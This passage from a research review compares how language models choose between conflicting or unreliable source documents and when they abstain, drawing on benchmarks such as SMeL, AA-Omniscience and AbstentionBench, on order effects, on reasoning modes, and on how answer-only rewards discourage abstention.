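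Most of these rates pool all six kinds of damage, so they only partly concern contradictions, and a model's accuracy can vary widely between kinds. GPT-4o gave the right code for 98.2% of the questions with missing information, but for less than 52% of those with any other kind of damage, including contradictions. "Missing information" was the code that models most often gave by mistake. A user who received it for contradictory documents would look for more documents instead of looking for the contradiction.

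RefusalBench and *Whose Facts Win?* partly agree on the open-weight families they share. RefusalBench measures refusal accuracy, the share of questions needing refusal that a model refused for the right reason. Llama 3.1 scored about three times as high at 70B as at 8B, and the 70B model also abstained far more than the 8B model in *Whose Facts Win?*. OLMo-2 did poorly in both studies, and its largest model scored only 19.3% on RefusalBench. The results differ for Qwen, where Qwen1.5 stayed below 17% on RefusalBench at every size up to 72B, but three of the four Qwen2.5 models abstained often on the conflicting tables in *Whose Facts Win?*. Either the habit changed between the two releases or the tests measure different things.

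Training can change a model's refusal habits. Muhamed and colleagues compared versions of OLMo-2 before and after direct preference optimisation, a training stage in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse replies. The later version had higher refusal accuracy at every size, and at 7B its accuracy was 3.4 times as high. By contrast, allowing Claude 4 Sonnet up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning improved its refusal accuracy by less than one point.

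### Which source the 2026 models choose

The models in both studies are old by late 2026. *What Counts as Evidence?* by Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) covers much newer ones, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, but its main results are about which side a model takes and don't include an abstention rate.

In the paper's central experiment, two sources disagree about a fact, and each has a record of how often its earlier reports proved true. The researchers ask a model which source has the better record and, in a separate prompt, which claim to support. They then swap the two records and change nothing else. A model that relies entirely on the records always switches to the other claim, an effect of 100 points, while a model that ignores them shows an effect of zero.

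| Model | Identified the better record | Effect of exchanging the records |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 6.3 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0% | 100.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0% | 73.0 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100.0% | 88.3 points |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 99.2% | 0.7 points |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 99.7% | 4.0 points |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 99.5% | 0.0 points |

All eight models could identify the more reliable source almost every time, but this hardly affected some models' answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro did something similar when it called Reuters more trustworthy but abstained instead of giving Reuters's answer. Schuster and colleagues found a related mismatch in the older open-weight models. In 38 of 195 comparisons, a model followed one source when the tables conflicted but named the other as more credible when asked directly.

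The two OpenAI models are at opposite ends of the table. GPT-5.4's answers depended little on the records but heavily on whether the reports rested on independent evidence (70.2 points), which barely affected GPT-6 Sol's answers (0.7 points). Qwen's 27B models kept the same habit across three releases, but prompting could change it. Two 27B Qwen models became more sensitive to the records, by 39.2 and 47.2 points, when Zhang and colleagues added an explicit principle for weighing evidence to an organised list of that evidence.

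Responding strongly to source records would probably help a model on resolvable conflicts like those in the SMeL Test. It doesn't show whether the model would decline to answer when free to do so, and GPT-6 Sol could have this skill and abstain either often or rarely.

### Abstention on recall questions

Tests of factual recall supply no documents, but they cover the newest models and separate wrong answers from abstentions. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) presented the first version of Artificial Analysis's test, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Version 1.1, from October 2026, has 3,000 questions. According to Artificial Analysis's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company removed questions that had become too easy, so scores from the two versions aren't directly comparable.

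For version 1.1, Artificial Analysis names the leading models on each measure. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. These two figures are enough to recover the underlying shares. The net score, as a fraction, is *N* = *c* − *w*, and the hallucination rate, the share of non-correct replies that are wrong answers, is *h* = *w*/(1 − *c*), so

*c* = (*N* + *h*)/(1 + *h*)

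Gemini 4 Carbon's scores of *N* = 0.54 and *h* = 0.11 mean that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly, and abstained or gave a partial answer on about 37%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has a net score of 46 and an accuracy of 68%, so it was wrong on 22% and abstained or gave a partial answer on only 10%.

The table sets these results beside those of four models from late 2025, which Kalai and colleagues ran on SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions described earlier:

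| Model | Test | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong, among non-correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | SimpleQA | 71% | 28% | 1% | 97% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37%* | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | SimpleQA | 37% | 30% | 33% | 48% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10%* | 69% |
| GPT-5 | SimpleQA | 49% | 44% | 7% | 86% |
| Grok 4 | SimpleQA | 49% | 47% | 4% | 92% |

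*Includes partial answers. All figures are rounded, and those in the last column are approximate.

In late 2025, Claude was the cautious model and Gemini almost never declined. A year later, the order had reversed. The two tests used different questions and prompts, so the table can't show exactly how much either family changed. But Artificial Analysis's own test also suggests a reversal. When the company launched the test in November 2025, Claude models had the lowest hallucination rates. In version 1.1, two Gemini 4 models have the lowest rates.

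The change at Anthropic is less certain than the one at Google because Fable and Opus are separate lines. The newer Claude Opus 5.5 has a net score of 48 and answered at most about 66% of the questions correctly, so it must have left at least about 15% unanswered or partly answered. This is consistent with Opus 5.5 having much the same habit as Opus 4.5.

Grok's results changed even on the first version of the test. Grok 4 had the highest accuracy at launch, and xAI's strong position came mainly from correct answers rather than a low hallucination rate. By April 2026, the later Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate of all, 17%, in Artificial Analysis's results. OpenAI had already made a similar change. GPT-5-thinking-mini abstained far more often on SimpleQA than o4-mini, which was released a few months earlier.

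Developers have some incentive to make such changes. Artificial Analysis bases 5% of its overall ranking on how low a model's hallucination rate is, and another 10% on accuracy.

More abstention isn't always an improvement. Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.1 tie when the penalty for a wrong answer is about 0.54 points, and Claude is ahead at any lower penalty. Gemini 4 Argon has an even lower hallucination rate than Carbon, at 4%, but it isn't among the top three for net score, so it must have left about half of the questions or more without a full answer. According to Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate in June 2026, at 1%. A model with only about a billion parameters knows few of the answers, so it must have declined nearly every question.

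### From recall to documents

If model families that are cautious on recall questions were also cautious with conflicting documents, the recall results would make up for some of the missing data. Only a few models appear in both kinds of test, and their results are mixed.

Llama 3.1 8B is the clearest evidence against models keeping the same habits across tests. It abstained on 31.2% of the recall questions in KGHaluBench, and Jung and Gonen found that it and Qwen2.5 7B were the models least likely to answer questions about things that don't exist. On Schuster and colleagues' conflicting tables, the same two models gave "Can't be answered" probabilities of 1.5% and 2.0%. The difference may come from the measurements, since the recall studies graded written replies and Schuster and colleagues compared the probabilities of three fixed options. It may also come from the task, because conflicting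 tables give the model two values it can repeat and a question about an unknown subject gives it none. Adding a fixed "Can't be answered" option to the recall questions and allowing free-form replies to the tables would separate the two explanations.

The evidence for o4-mini is more consistent. It almost never abstained on SimpleQA, and it refused fewer answerable questions in RefusalBench than any other model Muhamed and colleagues compared. OpenAI's o3, from the same generation, rarely abstained in the SMeL Test. This one generation of OpenAI's reasoning models does seem to rarely decline to answer across tasks.

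The HalluHard benchmark gives an indirect comparison, because its researchers ran some models both with and without web search. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*, it has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming, each followed by two more. It counts a citation as a hallucination if the source doesn't exist or doesn't support the model's claim.

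| Model | Hallucination rate, no web search | Hallucination rate, web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 53.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about 60% | about 30% |

GPT-5.2 did better from memory and Claude did better with search results, so choosing a model by its recall would have meant choosing the worse one for a system that searches the web. On the research questions, search nearly eliminated invented references for both models, but claims that went beyond their sources remained common, at 29.5% for Claude and 51.6% for GPT-5.2. These figures don't separate out cases where the pages contradicted one another or include abstention rates.

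Hallucination rates also varied within families on HalluHard. Without search, they ranged from 85.1% for GPT-5 nano to 71.8% for GPT-5, and from 79.5% for Claude Haiku to about 60% for Claude Opus. In a separate experiment with 350 short questions, models tended to abstain on invented subjects but gave false answers about obscure real ones, such as artworks in local galleries. The researchers suggest that models saw fragments about the obscure subjects in training, enough to prompt an answer but not a correct one. This is another reason to expect models to abstain more on invented subjects, such as those in the main SMeL dataset, than on ordinary questions.

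None of these studies tests whether current models' habits on recall questions carry over to conflicting documents. They show that Gemini 4 declines to answer many recall questions and that GPT-6 Sol follows the source with the better record, but they don't report how often either model abstains when its documents disagree. They also don't give separate shares of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions on conflicting documents for any model released in 2026.

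Tests of the chatbots that the public uses don't fill this gap either. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked several leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. In *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff assess the replies to 22 of the questions for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Some chatbots presented outdated information as current, or gave the rules of one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Both errors can happen when a model picks one of several conflicting pages. None of the five criteria counts non-answers separately. A chatbot that declined to answer might gain credit for transparency because it communicated its uncertainty, but the scores wouldn't show how often it declined.

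## Why reasoning models did better at choosing between two sources

On the SMeL Test's two-document task, even the weakest reasoning model failed less than half as often as the strongest conventional one. A reasoning model can assess each source in writing before it answers, which may help it act on that assessment. Reasoning in writing might instead make it less sensitive to the order of the documents. The gap could also come from other differences in how developers trained the models, or the task may happen to suit reasoning.

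The evidence best supports a combination of these explanations. Reasoning seems to help a model use a judgement it could already make, if a better answer is available and the reply is short. But this remains an inference, because nobody appears to have run the SMeL questions on the same model with and without reasoning.

### Judging the sources and using the judgement

According to Ahdritz and Kleiman, every model in their study could correctly identify the better sources when asked. The conventional models often gave the wrong figure even though they could distinguish an encyclopedia from fan fiction.

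A language model produces each word from the preceding text, including text the model has just written. If a reasoning model writes that the second document is fiction and its budget figure is unreliable, that sentence can influence which figure the model gives in its answer. Ahdritz and Kleiman propose that reasoning helps in this way, though imperfectly.

The SMeL prompt probably widens the gap because it instructs models to write only the answer. A reasoning model can still compare the sources in its chain of reasoning, whereas a conventional model has to give a figure straight away. Some of the gap might disappear if conventional models could comment on each source first.

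Models seem to find it harder to use a judgement about which source to trust than to make one. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) compares thinking and non-thinking modes in models that judge other models' answers. Both modes were right on 93.4% of ordinary chat questions. On hard questions, both were right on only 56.3%, and only the thinking mode was right on a further 22.5%. Telling an encyclopedia from a fan-fiction site is an easy judgement, so reasoning has little room to improve it.

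The strongest support for this explanation comes from an experiment that trained models to write down their judgements. In *From Evidence to Judgment*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2025) took four conventional models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Mistral lines and trained each one to begin its response with a verdict on every document, including a quality label based on the document's web address. The model then names the type of conflict and either answers or refuses.

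Any training on such questions might help, so Mishra and colleagues also trained models on the final replies alone. With a 40-word prompt, this answer-only training did worse on all four of their measures, including how often the reply adopted the correct answer when there was only one.

This result has two weaknesses as an explanation of the SMeL gap. The written verdicts contain information that the final replies lack, so the models that learned from them may have learned more. Making those models skip the verdicts at test time would show whether writing them matters. Also, only 37 of the 736 test questions involve misinformation, the category closest to the SMeL Test.

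Asking a model to judge its sources doesn't always improve its answers much. Liu and colleagues had GPT-OSS 20B assess how trustworthy its documents were before it rewrote its answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Its score rose only from 85.03 to 85.19. But GPT-OSS is a reasoning model, so it may already have been making such assessments.

A written judgement can also accompany an answer without causing it. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) gave models a document that contradicted what they had learned in training. In 71 cases, a model followed the document under one prompt and rejected it under another. With phrases such as "the document says" removed, the model's two written explanations were almost as similar on average (0.784) as when it gave the same answer both times (0.817). The average for explanations of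 unrelated questions was 0.140.

In one of these cases, a document called the Japanese astronomer Tsutomu Seki a politician. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same three facts about him whether it partly accepted the claim or rejected it. The hidden reasoning of the three reasoning models varied more with the decision than their visible explanations did, mainly because of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The experiment tested one document against the model's memory, so it doesn't directly explain how models choose between two documents, but it shows why criticism of a source in a model's reasoning isn't proof that the criticism determined the answer.

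### The order of the documents

In the shuffled SMeL prompts, the reliable document came first about half the time. Ahdritz and Kleiman compared four models' accuracy between the two orders. The averages below use the midpoints of their published ranges. A positive number means the model did better when the reliable document came first.

| Model | Average effect of putting the reliable document first | Source pairs with a clear effect | Non-correct rate in the better order |
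|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +13.7 points | 11 of 12 | about 25% |
| GPT-4o | −10.3 points | 8 of 12 | about 15% |
| Gemma 3 27B | −1.6 points | 2 of 12 | about 22% |
| o3-mini | +0.5 points | 3 of 12 | about 4% |

Llama favoured the earlier document and GPT-4o the later one, while o3-mini was mostly unaffected by the order. The three clear effects in o3-mini were small and not all in the same direction.

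Document order can't account for all the errors, because every model made some in both orders. The last column of the table shows an estimate of how often each model would fail if the documents always came in the order it handled better. By this estimate, GPT-4o would still fail almost four times as often as o3-mini. The same estimate suggests that order explains about a third of the gap between those two models and about a quarter of the gap between Llama and o3-mini.

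Gemma 3 27B, a conventional model, is an even clearer counterexample. It had almost no overall preference for either position, yet it failed on nearly a quarter of the questions. Removing a model's dependence on order is therefore not enough to make it choose well.

The result for o3-mini is also less informative than it looks, because its small order effect could be a consequence of its accuracy and not the cause. If a model fails on 4% of questions overall, its failure rates in the two orders can't differ by more than about 8 points, even if every failure happens in one order. Ahdritz and Kleiman published no order results for o3, o4-mini or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

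For GPT-4o, document order mattered most when the unreliable document came from a more persuasive source. The average effect was 17.8 points when that document came from Reddit and 2.2 points when it came from an unknown source. GPT-4o may rely on position when the difference in source quality doesn't decide its answer. If so, a model that makes better use of source quality will also depend less on order, and the two explanations overlap.

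Other evidence does suggest that writing out steps reduces order effects. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions, moved the correct option through positions A to D, and compared each model's scores at its best and worst positions. All eight ran with thinking off, so the test isolates the effect of adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. Adding it reduced the average gap from 8.0 to 3.5 points. The gap fell from 15.3 to 5.1 points for Qwen3 1.7B, but stayed at 3.6 for GPT-5.2 and rose from 1.6 to 3.4 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

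Order may matter less in newer conventional models too. Li and colleagues also placed one useful document at five positions among 20. On English questions, the gap between positions was 2.1 to 2.8 points for GPT-5.2, two DeepSeek models and the three largest Qwen3 models, all run without thinking. Finding one useful document is a different task from choosing between two competing ones, so these models could still favour one position when two documents conflict.

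### Differences in training

The SMeL study compared different models rather than the same model with and without reasoning. The models differed in size, age and training data, and any of these could affect how a model treats sources. Even OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini differ in much more than whether they reason.

Claude 3.7 could have provided a cleaner test, because users can turn its reasoning on and off, but Ahdritz and Kleiman ran it only with reasoning off. Age alone doesn't explain its poor result, since the version they used dates from February 2025, a few weeks after o3-mini. The result also suggests that training a model to reason doesn't help much when the model doesn't write out its reasoning, but confirming this would require a run with reasoning on.

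But training can change how a model weighs sources. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) tested the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 3 at four stages of training. They measured how much more a sensible description of a method influenced the model than misplaced technical jargon did, on a scale where 1 means complete reliance on a source. The difference was 0.44 after the earliest stage and 0.61 after the last, which rewarded the model for answers that software could check. The model wrote out its reasoning at all four stages, so written reasoning alone can't explain the improvement.

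The same training barely improved OLMo's response to impossible statistics, even though it improved the model's use of another clue about quality. The difference in influence between valid and impossible numbers was 0.02 at the earliest stage and 0.06 at the last.

### Experiments that switch reasoning on and off

Pradhan and Goley also ran the most relevant comparison of the same model in two modes, using Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Qwen3 32B. Each model read a workplace chat in which four sources gave different estimates of a quantity, such as the share of customers a company keeps, and then had to give its own.

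They expressed each estimate as a position between the average of the other sources, at 0, and the figure from one particular source, at 1. If the others averaged 82% and the dissenting analyst reported 49%, an estimate of 52% would score about 0.9. In some versions, the analyst gave only a number. In others, the analyst also described a sound method and reported statistics, which could be valid or impossible. The table shows how much more influence the analyst had with a sound method and valid statistics than with a number alone:

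| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.11 | 0.24 |

Reasoning changed the Claude models very little. Qwen's increase was larger and came almost entirely from giving less weight to the unsupported number. Models score well on the SMeL Test by ignoring a weak source while keeping a better one, so Qwen's result is some evidence that reasoning helps a model use its judgement.

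Reasoning didn't help any of the models discount impossible statistics. One analyst claimed a margin of error that was impossibly small for a sample of 2,400 accounts. Pradhan and Goley report that impossible numbers had nearly the same influence as valid ones, within 0.03 for every model in both modes. A baseline elsewhere in their paper shows a larger gap of 0.08 for Sonnet.

The models could detect this flaw. When Sonnet reviewed the claim on its own, it identified the impossible margin every time. Reasoning in the chat gave it an opportunity to act on that judgement, but it often didn't. It questioned the statistic in only 29.4% of its reasoning, and in about half of those cases it still endorsed the analyst. In one case, Sonnet called the margin suspicious, then recommended giving the analyst "significant weight".

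This test is harder than choosing between *Britannica* and fan fiction because the clue is how two numbers relate rather than a web address. The experiment also measured influence rather than correct answers, so it can't show how many SMeL errors reasoning would remove.

Li and colleagues compared DeepSeek-V3.2 with thinking on and off on their 20-document questions. They found 65 questions on which thinking gave better results and looked for the reason:

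- In 38.4% of these cases, the model without thinking had failed to compare or reconcile conflicting documents.
- In 27.7%, it had missed the most relevant document.
- In the remaining 33.9%, the replies gave no clear reason.

The evidence that thinking helps with conflict therefore comes from about 25 questions. Li and colleagues chose the 65 questions because thinking had helped on them, so the percentages don't show how often it made things worse. The conflicts were also accidental, since the other 19 documents were chosen at random from the same dataset.

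Conflicting evidence can still lower a model's scores when it reasons. *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026) tests models on conflicts between ordinary text and a structured database of facts. In one group of tests, conflicting evidence lowered the scores of Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-V3.2, both in thinking mode, by 21 to 47 points. These results don't show whether the models would have lost more or less without thinking.

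Reasoning does not help on every related task. HalluHard found no gain for DeepSeek Reasoner over DeepSeek Chat, and Gemini 3.8 Flash was slightly worse at naming the cause of a conflict when it reasoned more.

### When a better answer is present and short

The two-document task may suit reasoning unusually well. One document contains the right figure, so a model that rejects the other can still answer with that figure. The reply is also only a few words long, which gives the model little room to repeat information it has rejected.

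The SMeL summary task removes both advantages. The model again receives a reliable and an unreliable document, but each contributes a different fact, so the reliable document offers no replacement for the unreliable one's claim. The model must write a factual passage and leave out anything that only the unreliable document supports. Another model then checks whether the unreliable document influenced the summary.

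The table shows how often it did, averaged over the three reliable sources. The averages come from the published results for each pair. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 4B are missing because their results are incomplete.

| Model | 4chan | Unknown source | Fan fiction | Reddit | All 12 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Reasoning models* | | | | | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.4% | 8.9% | 13.8% | 62.6% | 23.2% |
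| o3-mini | 17.0% | 22.5% | 35.4% | 69.2% | 36.0% |
| o4-mini | 27.7% | 28.0% | 37.9% | 73.3% | 41.7% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 42.7% | 52.5% | 72.5% | 54.0% |
| *Conventional models* | | | | | |
| GPT-4o | 26.1% | 27.6% | 39.0% | 70.6% | 40.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.2% | 42.2% | 39.1% | 70.0% | 46.6% |
| Claude 3.7 | 63.9% | 38.6% | 80.3% | 87.0% | 67.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 61.7% | 58.2% | 65.0% | 89.8% | 68.7% |

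The clean division between the two groups disappears in the summaries. o4-mini did about as well as GPT-4o, although it had failed far less often on the two-document questions. o3 had also done better than GPT-4o on those questions, but it did worse on the summaries. When 4chan was the weak source, claims from 4chan appeared in 41% to 54% of o3's summaries, depending on the reliable source, compared with 20% to 31% of GPT-4o's.

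Gemini and o3-mini still led, so reasoning models as a group kept their advantage. The models differed least on Reddit, whose claims every model used in most of its summaries. Using its claims is also easier to defend than using those of the other sources, since many Reddit posts are accurate.

Summary length could explain part of o3's poor result. A longer summary has room for more facts, including bad ones, and the grader counts a single bad fact as a failure. Comparing summaries of equal length would show whether o3 was less selective or just wrote more.

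In one of its failures, Gemini correctly recognised that a source was fiction but still used a detail from it as fact. The task was to summarise an invented agency using a Wikipedia-style article and a piece of fan fiction. Early in its reasoning, Gemini described fan fiction as "creative writing, not a factual source". It planned to use the story's grant programs only if another document confirmed them, and none did. Its first draft still mentioned grants for local projects, and the final summary named the "Climate Resilience Grant Program", which existed only in the story.

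Ahdritz and Kleiman describe this as a common pattern, in which Gemini identifies an unreliable source and then gradually stops taking its own warning into account. Writing the judgement down was not enough, because Gemini also included the story's content in its plan and drafts. In the two-document task, the warning and the answer are closer together, and the encyclopedia provides a figure to use instead. The pattern therefore fits the ideas that reasoning helps a model use its judgement and that this works best for short answers.

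Task design may also explain why studies disagree about whether reasoning helps models ignore unwanted text. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested 38 models on graduate economics questions with and without an irrelevant passage. The passage reduced accuracy as much in models that reason by default as in models with no reasoning mode. *IRB* (2026) instead found reasoning models more reliable when a search returned unhelpful documents. Those documents were plainly useless and the models could rely on what they already knew, whereas the economics passage was meant to distract. Neither result isolates the effect of reasoning, because each study compares different models.

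The summary task both lengthens the reply and removes the better answer, so it can't separate the effects of the two changes. Asking for a paragraph while keeping the conflicting documents would test the effect of length. The SMeL Test already tests the effect of removing the better answer, by asking for a short answer and supplying only the unreliable document. In that test, o3 gave the unreliable answer almost every time.

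### An experiment to separate the explanations

A better experiment would use one model with a reasoning switch and give it the same conflicting documents under four conditions:

1. With reasoning off, the model gives only the answer.
2. With reasoning off, it describes both documents without judging them, then answers.
3. With reasoning off, it rates the reliability of both sources, then answers.
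4. With reasoning on, it gives only the answer.

The second condition shows whether any extra writing helps or whether the model has to write about source quality. Each pair of documents should appear in both orders, and the task should ask for a figure in one version and a paragraph in another. The explanations then predict different results:

| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Reasoning lets the model use its judgement | Rating the sources removes most of the errors that full reasoning removes, while describing them helps much less |
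| Reasoning reduces dependence on order | Reasoning removes errors mainly when the documents come in the model's less favourable order |
| Other training differences produce the gap | Turning reasoning on makes little difference |
| The task suits reasoning | Reasoning helps much more with a figure than with a paragraph |

The documents need careful control. Schuster and colleagues used equally plausible values so that models couldn't choose based on content alone. The experiment could also swap the values between the sources, so that *Britannica* gives $11 billion in one version and $9.5 billion in the other.

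Turning reasoning off may not stop it completely. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) compares several ways to suppress it, from using the official switch alone to starting the model's reply with "The answer is". Researchers who use only the switch should read the replies and exclude any that contain reasoning, or use the stronger method of starting the model's reply.

Comparisons of a model with thinking on and off need to count wrong answers and abstentions separately, because thinking can affect both. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained on more than 58% of factual questions with thinking off, and gave more wrong answers with it on. Such a model could appear to choose better between sources on the SMeL score when it was only answering more often.

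Fully testing whether training explains the gap requires versions of the same model from before and after reasoning training, such as the published stages of OLMo 3, each run with and without a written chain of thought. Running one model in both modes can't fully test this, because the training may change its answers even when reasoning is turned off. If the later version does better than the earlier one even without a chain of thought, training explains part of the gap. If it does better only when it writes one, the training may mainly have taught it to make better use of the chain of thought.

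With 7,200 questions per condition, as in the SMeL Test, the margin of error on a difference between two failure rates near 20% would be about 1.3 points. The gap between conventional and reasoning models was more than ten times that, so a factor that accounts for only a quarter of the gap should be easy to detect.

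## When "I don't know" is the right answer, reasoning models lose their lead

A search for the invented agency's budget might return only the fan-fiction story, with no encyclopedia article to contradict it. The SMeL Test has a separate task for this situation, called "ignoring dubious sources". Each prompt contains one unreliable document that answers the question and 15 irrelevant web pages. Ahdritz and Kleiman count any reply other than "I don't know" as a failure.

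The printed instructions are identical to those for the task with two contradictory documents, where "I don't know" counts as a failure. To do well on both tasks, a model has to answer when it has a good source and say "I don't know" when it doesn't.

The "alone" columns below show how often each model failed to abstain. The last column shows how often the model did not give the correct answer when the prompt also contained a reliable document, averaged over the same three unreliable sources.

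| Model | 4chan alone | Fan fiction alone | Unknown source alone | With a reliable document too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Reasoning models* | | | | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.3% | 71.3% | 46.7% | 6.9% |
| o4-mini | 95.8% | 96.7% | 99.7% | 3.5% |
| o3-mini | 98.2% | 98.3% | 99.7% | 4.3% |
| o3 | 99.2% | 99.8% | 100.0% | 6.1% |
| *Conventional models* | | | | |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.3% | 91.8% | 96.2% | 27.4% |
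| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.5% | 91.2% | 96.2% | 29.7% |
| Claude 3.7 | 97.3% | 99.8% | 83.2% | 16.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 99.3% | 99.2% | 100.0% | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 99.8% | 99.3% | 17.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 19.9% |

OpenAI's three reasoning models did no better than the conventional models. Llama 3.3 70B, which had the worst overall result with two documents, abstained a little more often than any of the reasoning models.

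o3 answered 99.8% of the time when it had only the fan-fiction story. When it also had a reliable document, it failed on only 4.7% of the questions. It could evidently distinguish the weaker source from the reliable one, but it still used the story when it had nothing better.

Gemini abstained on about 48% of these questions, but on at most 9.3% of the questions with two documents, if abstentions count as failures there. A general reluctance to answer therefore can't be the whole explanation. Fan fiction misled Gemini far more often than 4chan did, which is odd since fan fiction is openly fictional. Gemini answered only about 150 questions per source, but the 34-point gap is much too large to be chance.

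If the models received equal numbers of both kinds of question, with these three unreliable sources, Gemini would succeed on about 71%, o4-mini on just under 50% and o3 on 47%. A program that always replied "I don't know" would score 50%, beating nine of the ten models.

The task isn't entirely fair to the models. The prompt tells them to discard sources that are "less trustworthy", but that comparison is hard to make when only one document is relevant. Ahdritz and Kleiman describe a stricter instruction, to ignore any source that isn't unambiguously trustworthy, but their printed prompt doesn't include it. The prompt also rules out replies like "$9.5 billion, according to a fan-fiction story", which many users would be happy with.

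### AbstentionBench

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, found a similar weakness on questions that have nothing to do with bad sources. They combined 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions and ran 20 models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all of which are old by late 2026. The questions are of six kinds:

| Why the model should abstain | Example |
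|---|---|
| Nobody knows the answer | Which country will host the 2050 Olympics? |
| The question assumes something false | When did George Orwell write *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*? |
| The model's knowledge may be out of date | What is the latest audience score for a current television series? |
| The answer is a matter of opinion | Who is the most innovative contemporary inventor? |
| The supplied information is incomplete | What does a university hold every February, given a passage that mentions no February event? |
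| The user's meaning is unclear | When did "we" last miss the college basketball tournament? |

None of the datasets is built on contradictory documents. Questions with incomplete information come closest to the SMeL task, because there too the model has a text that doesn't justify an answer.

The main measure is recall, the share of questions needing abstention on which the model abstained. Kirichenko and colleagues count asking for clarification, adding a serious caveat or setting out several perspectives as abstention. A reply that gave both of the agency's budgets might therefore count as an abstention, whereas it would be wrong on the SMeL Test. The judge model's prompt also includes a label showing whether abstention was right, which could sway its decision on borderline replies.

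To isolate the effect of reasoning, Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the conventional models from which developers had made them. DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B comes from Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 32B comes from Qwen2.5 32B:

| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B | 81% | 46% |
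| Qwen2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1 32B | 80% | 43% |

Recall fell by 20 points in one pair and 28 in the other. The paper's headline figure, a 24% average drop, matches the mean of these two differences, so it is in percentage points. Relative to the original recall, the drops were 30% and 39%.

The losses extended to mathematics and science, the subjects for which developers had trained the reasoning models. Most models on the benchmark rarely abstained when they should have answered, so the losses weren't a side effect of removing unnecessary refusals.

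Longer reasoning generally didn't improve abstention. When Kirichenko and colleagues allowed s1.1 more tokens, up to 4,096, before making it answer, its accuracy rose, but its abstention recall stayed level on one set of mathematics problems and fell on another. OpenAI's o1 had an abstention recall on science questions of 63% at low reasoning effort, 78% at medium and 60% at high, and its recall barely changed on two mathematics sets.

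### How far the comparison reaches

Ravikumar (2026) points out in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, a position paper on how to evaluate abstention, that the 24% figure averages only two pairs of models. That is a small basis for a claim about reasoning models in general.

Kirichenko and colleagues may also have widened the gap by adding the words "Final Answer:" after s1.1's reasoning, a step that conventional models don't need. Those words invite a definite answer, and without them a model that had noticed a missing fact might have said so. Running s1.1 with a neutral phrase instead would show how much of the 28-point drop comes from the wording.

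*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) makes a broader comparison of six pairs of reasoning and conventional models. The conventional models were better at abstaining than at answering, although this result came mainly from four of the six pairs. Relative to how well they answered, the reasoning models abstained less well than the conventional ones, and they tended to write long chains of reasoning on questions they should have declined.

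This makes it less likely that Kirichenko and colleagues chose two unusual pairs. But the gap between answering and abstaining can widen partly because models answer better, which is the purpose of reasoning training, so its size alone doesn't show how much abstention fell.

### Rewards that pay only for an answer

One explanation for the lost lead is reinforcement fine-tuning, a common way to train reasoning models. The model attempts a problem several times, software checks each final answer against the known solution, and training makes the attempts with correct answers more likely.

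Suppose a model attempts a problem eight times. Two answers are right, five are wrong, and one reply is "I don't know". A right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, so the average reward is 0.25. A widely used method called GRPO compares each attempt with this average:

- right answer: 1 − 0.25 = +0.75
- wrong answer: 0 − 0.25 = −0.25
- "I don't know": 0 − 0.25 = −0.25

Training therefore discourages abstaining as much as answering wrongly. If none of the eight attempts is right, they all score the average and training favours none of them, so abstaining never gains an advantage, however hard the problem is. OpenAI's argument about accuracy scores, described earlier, also applies to this training signal.

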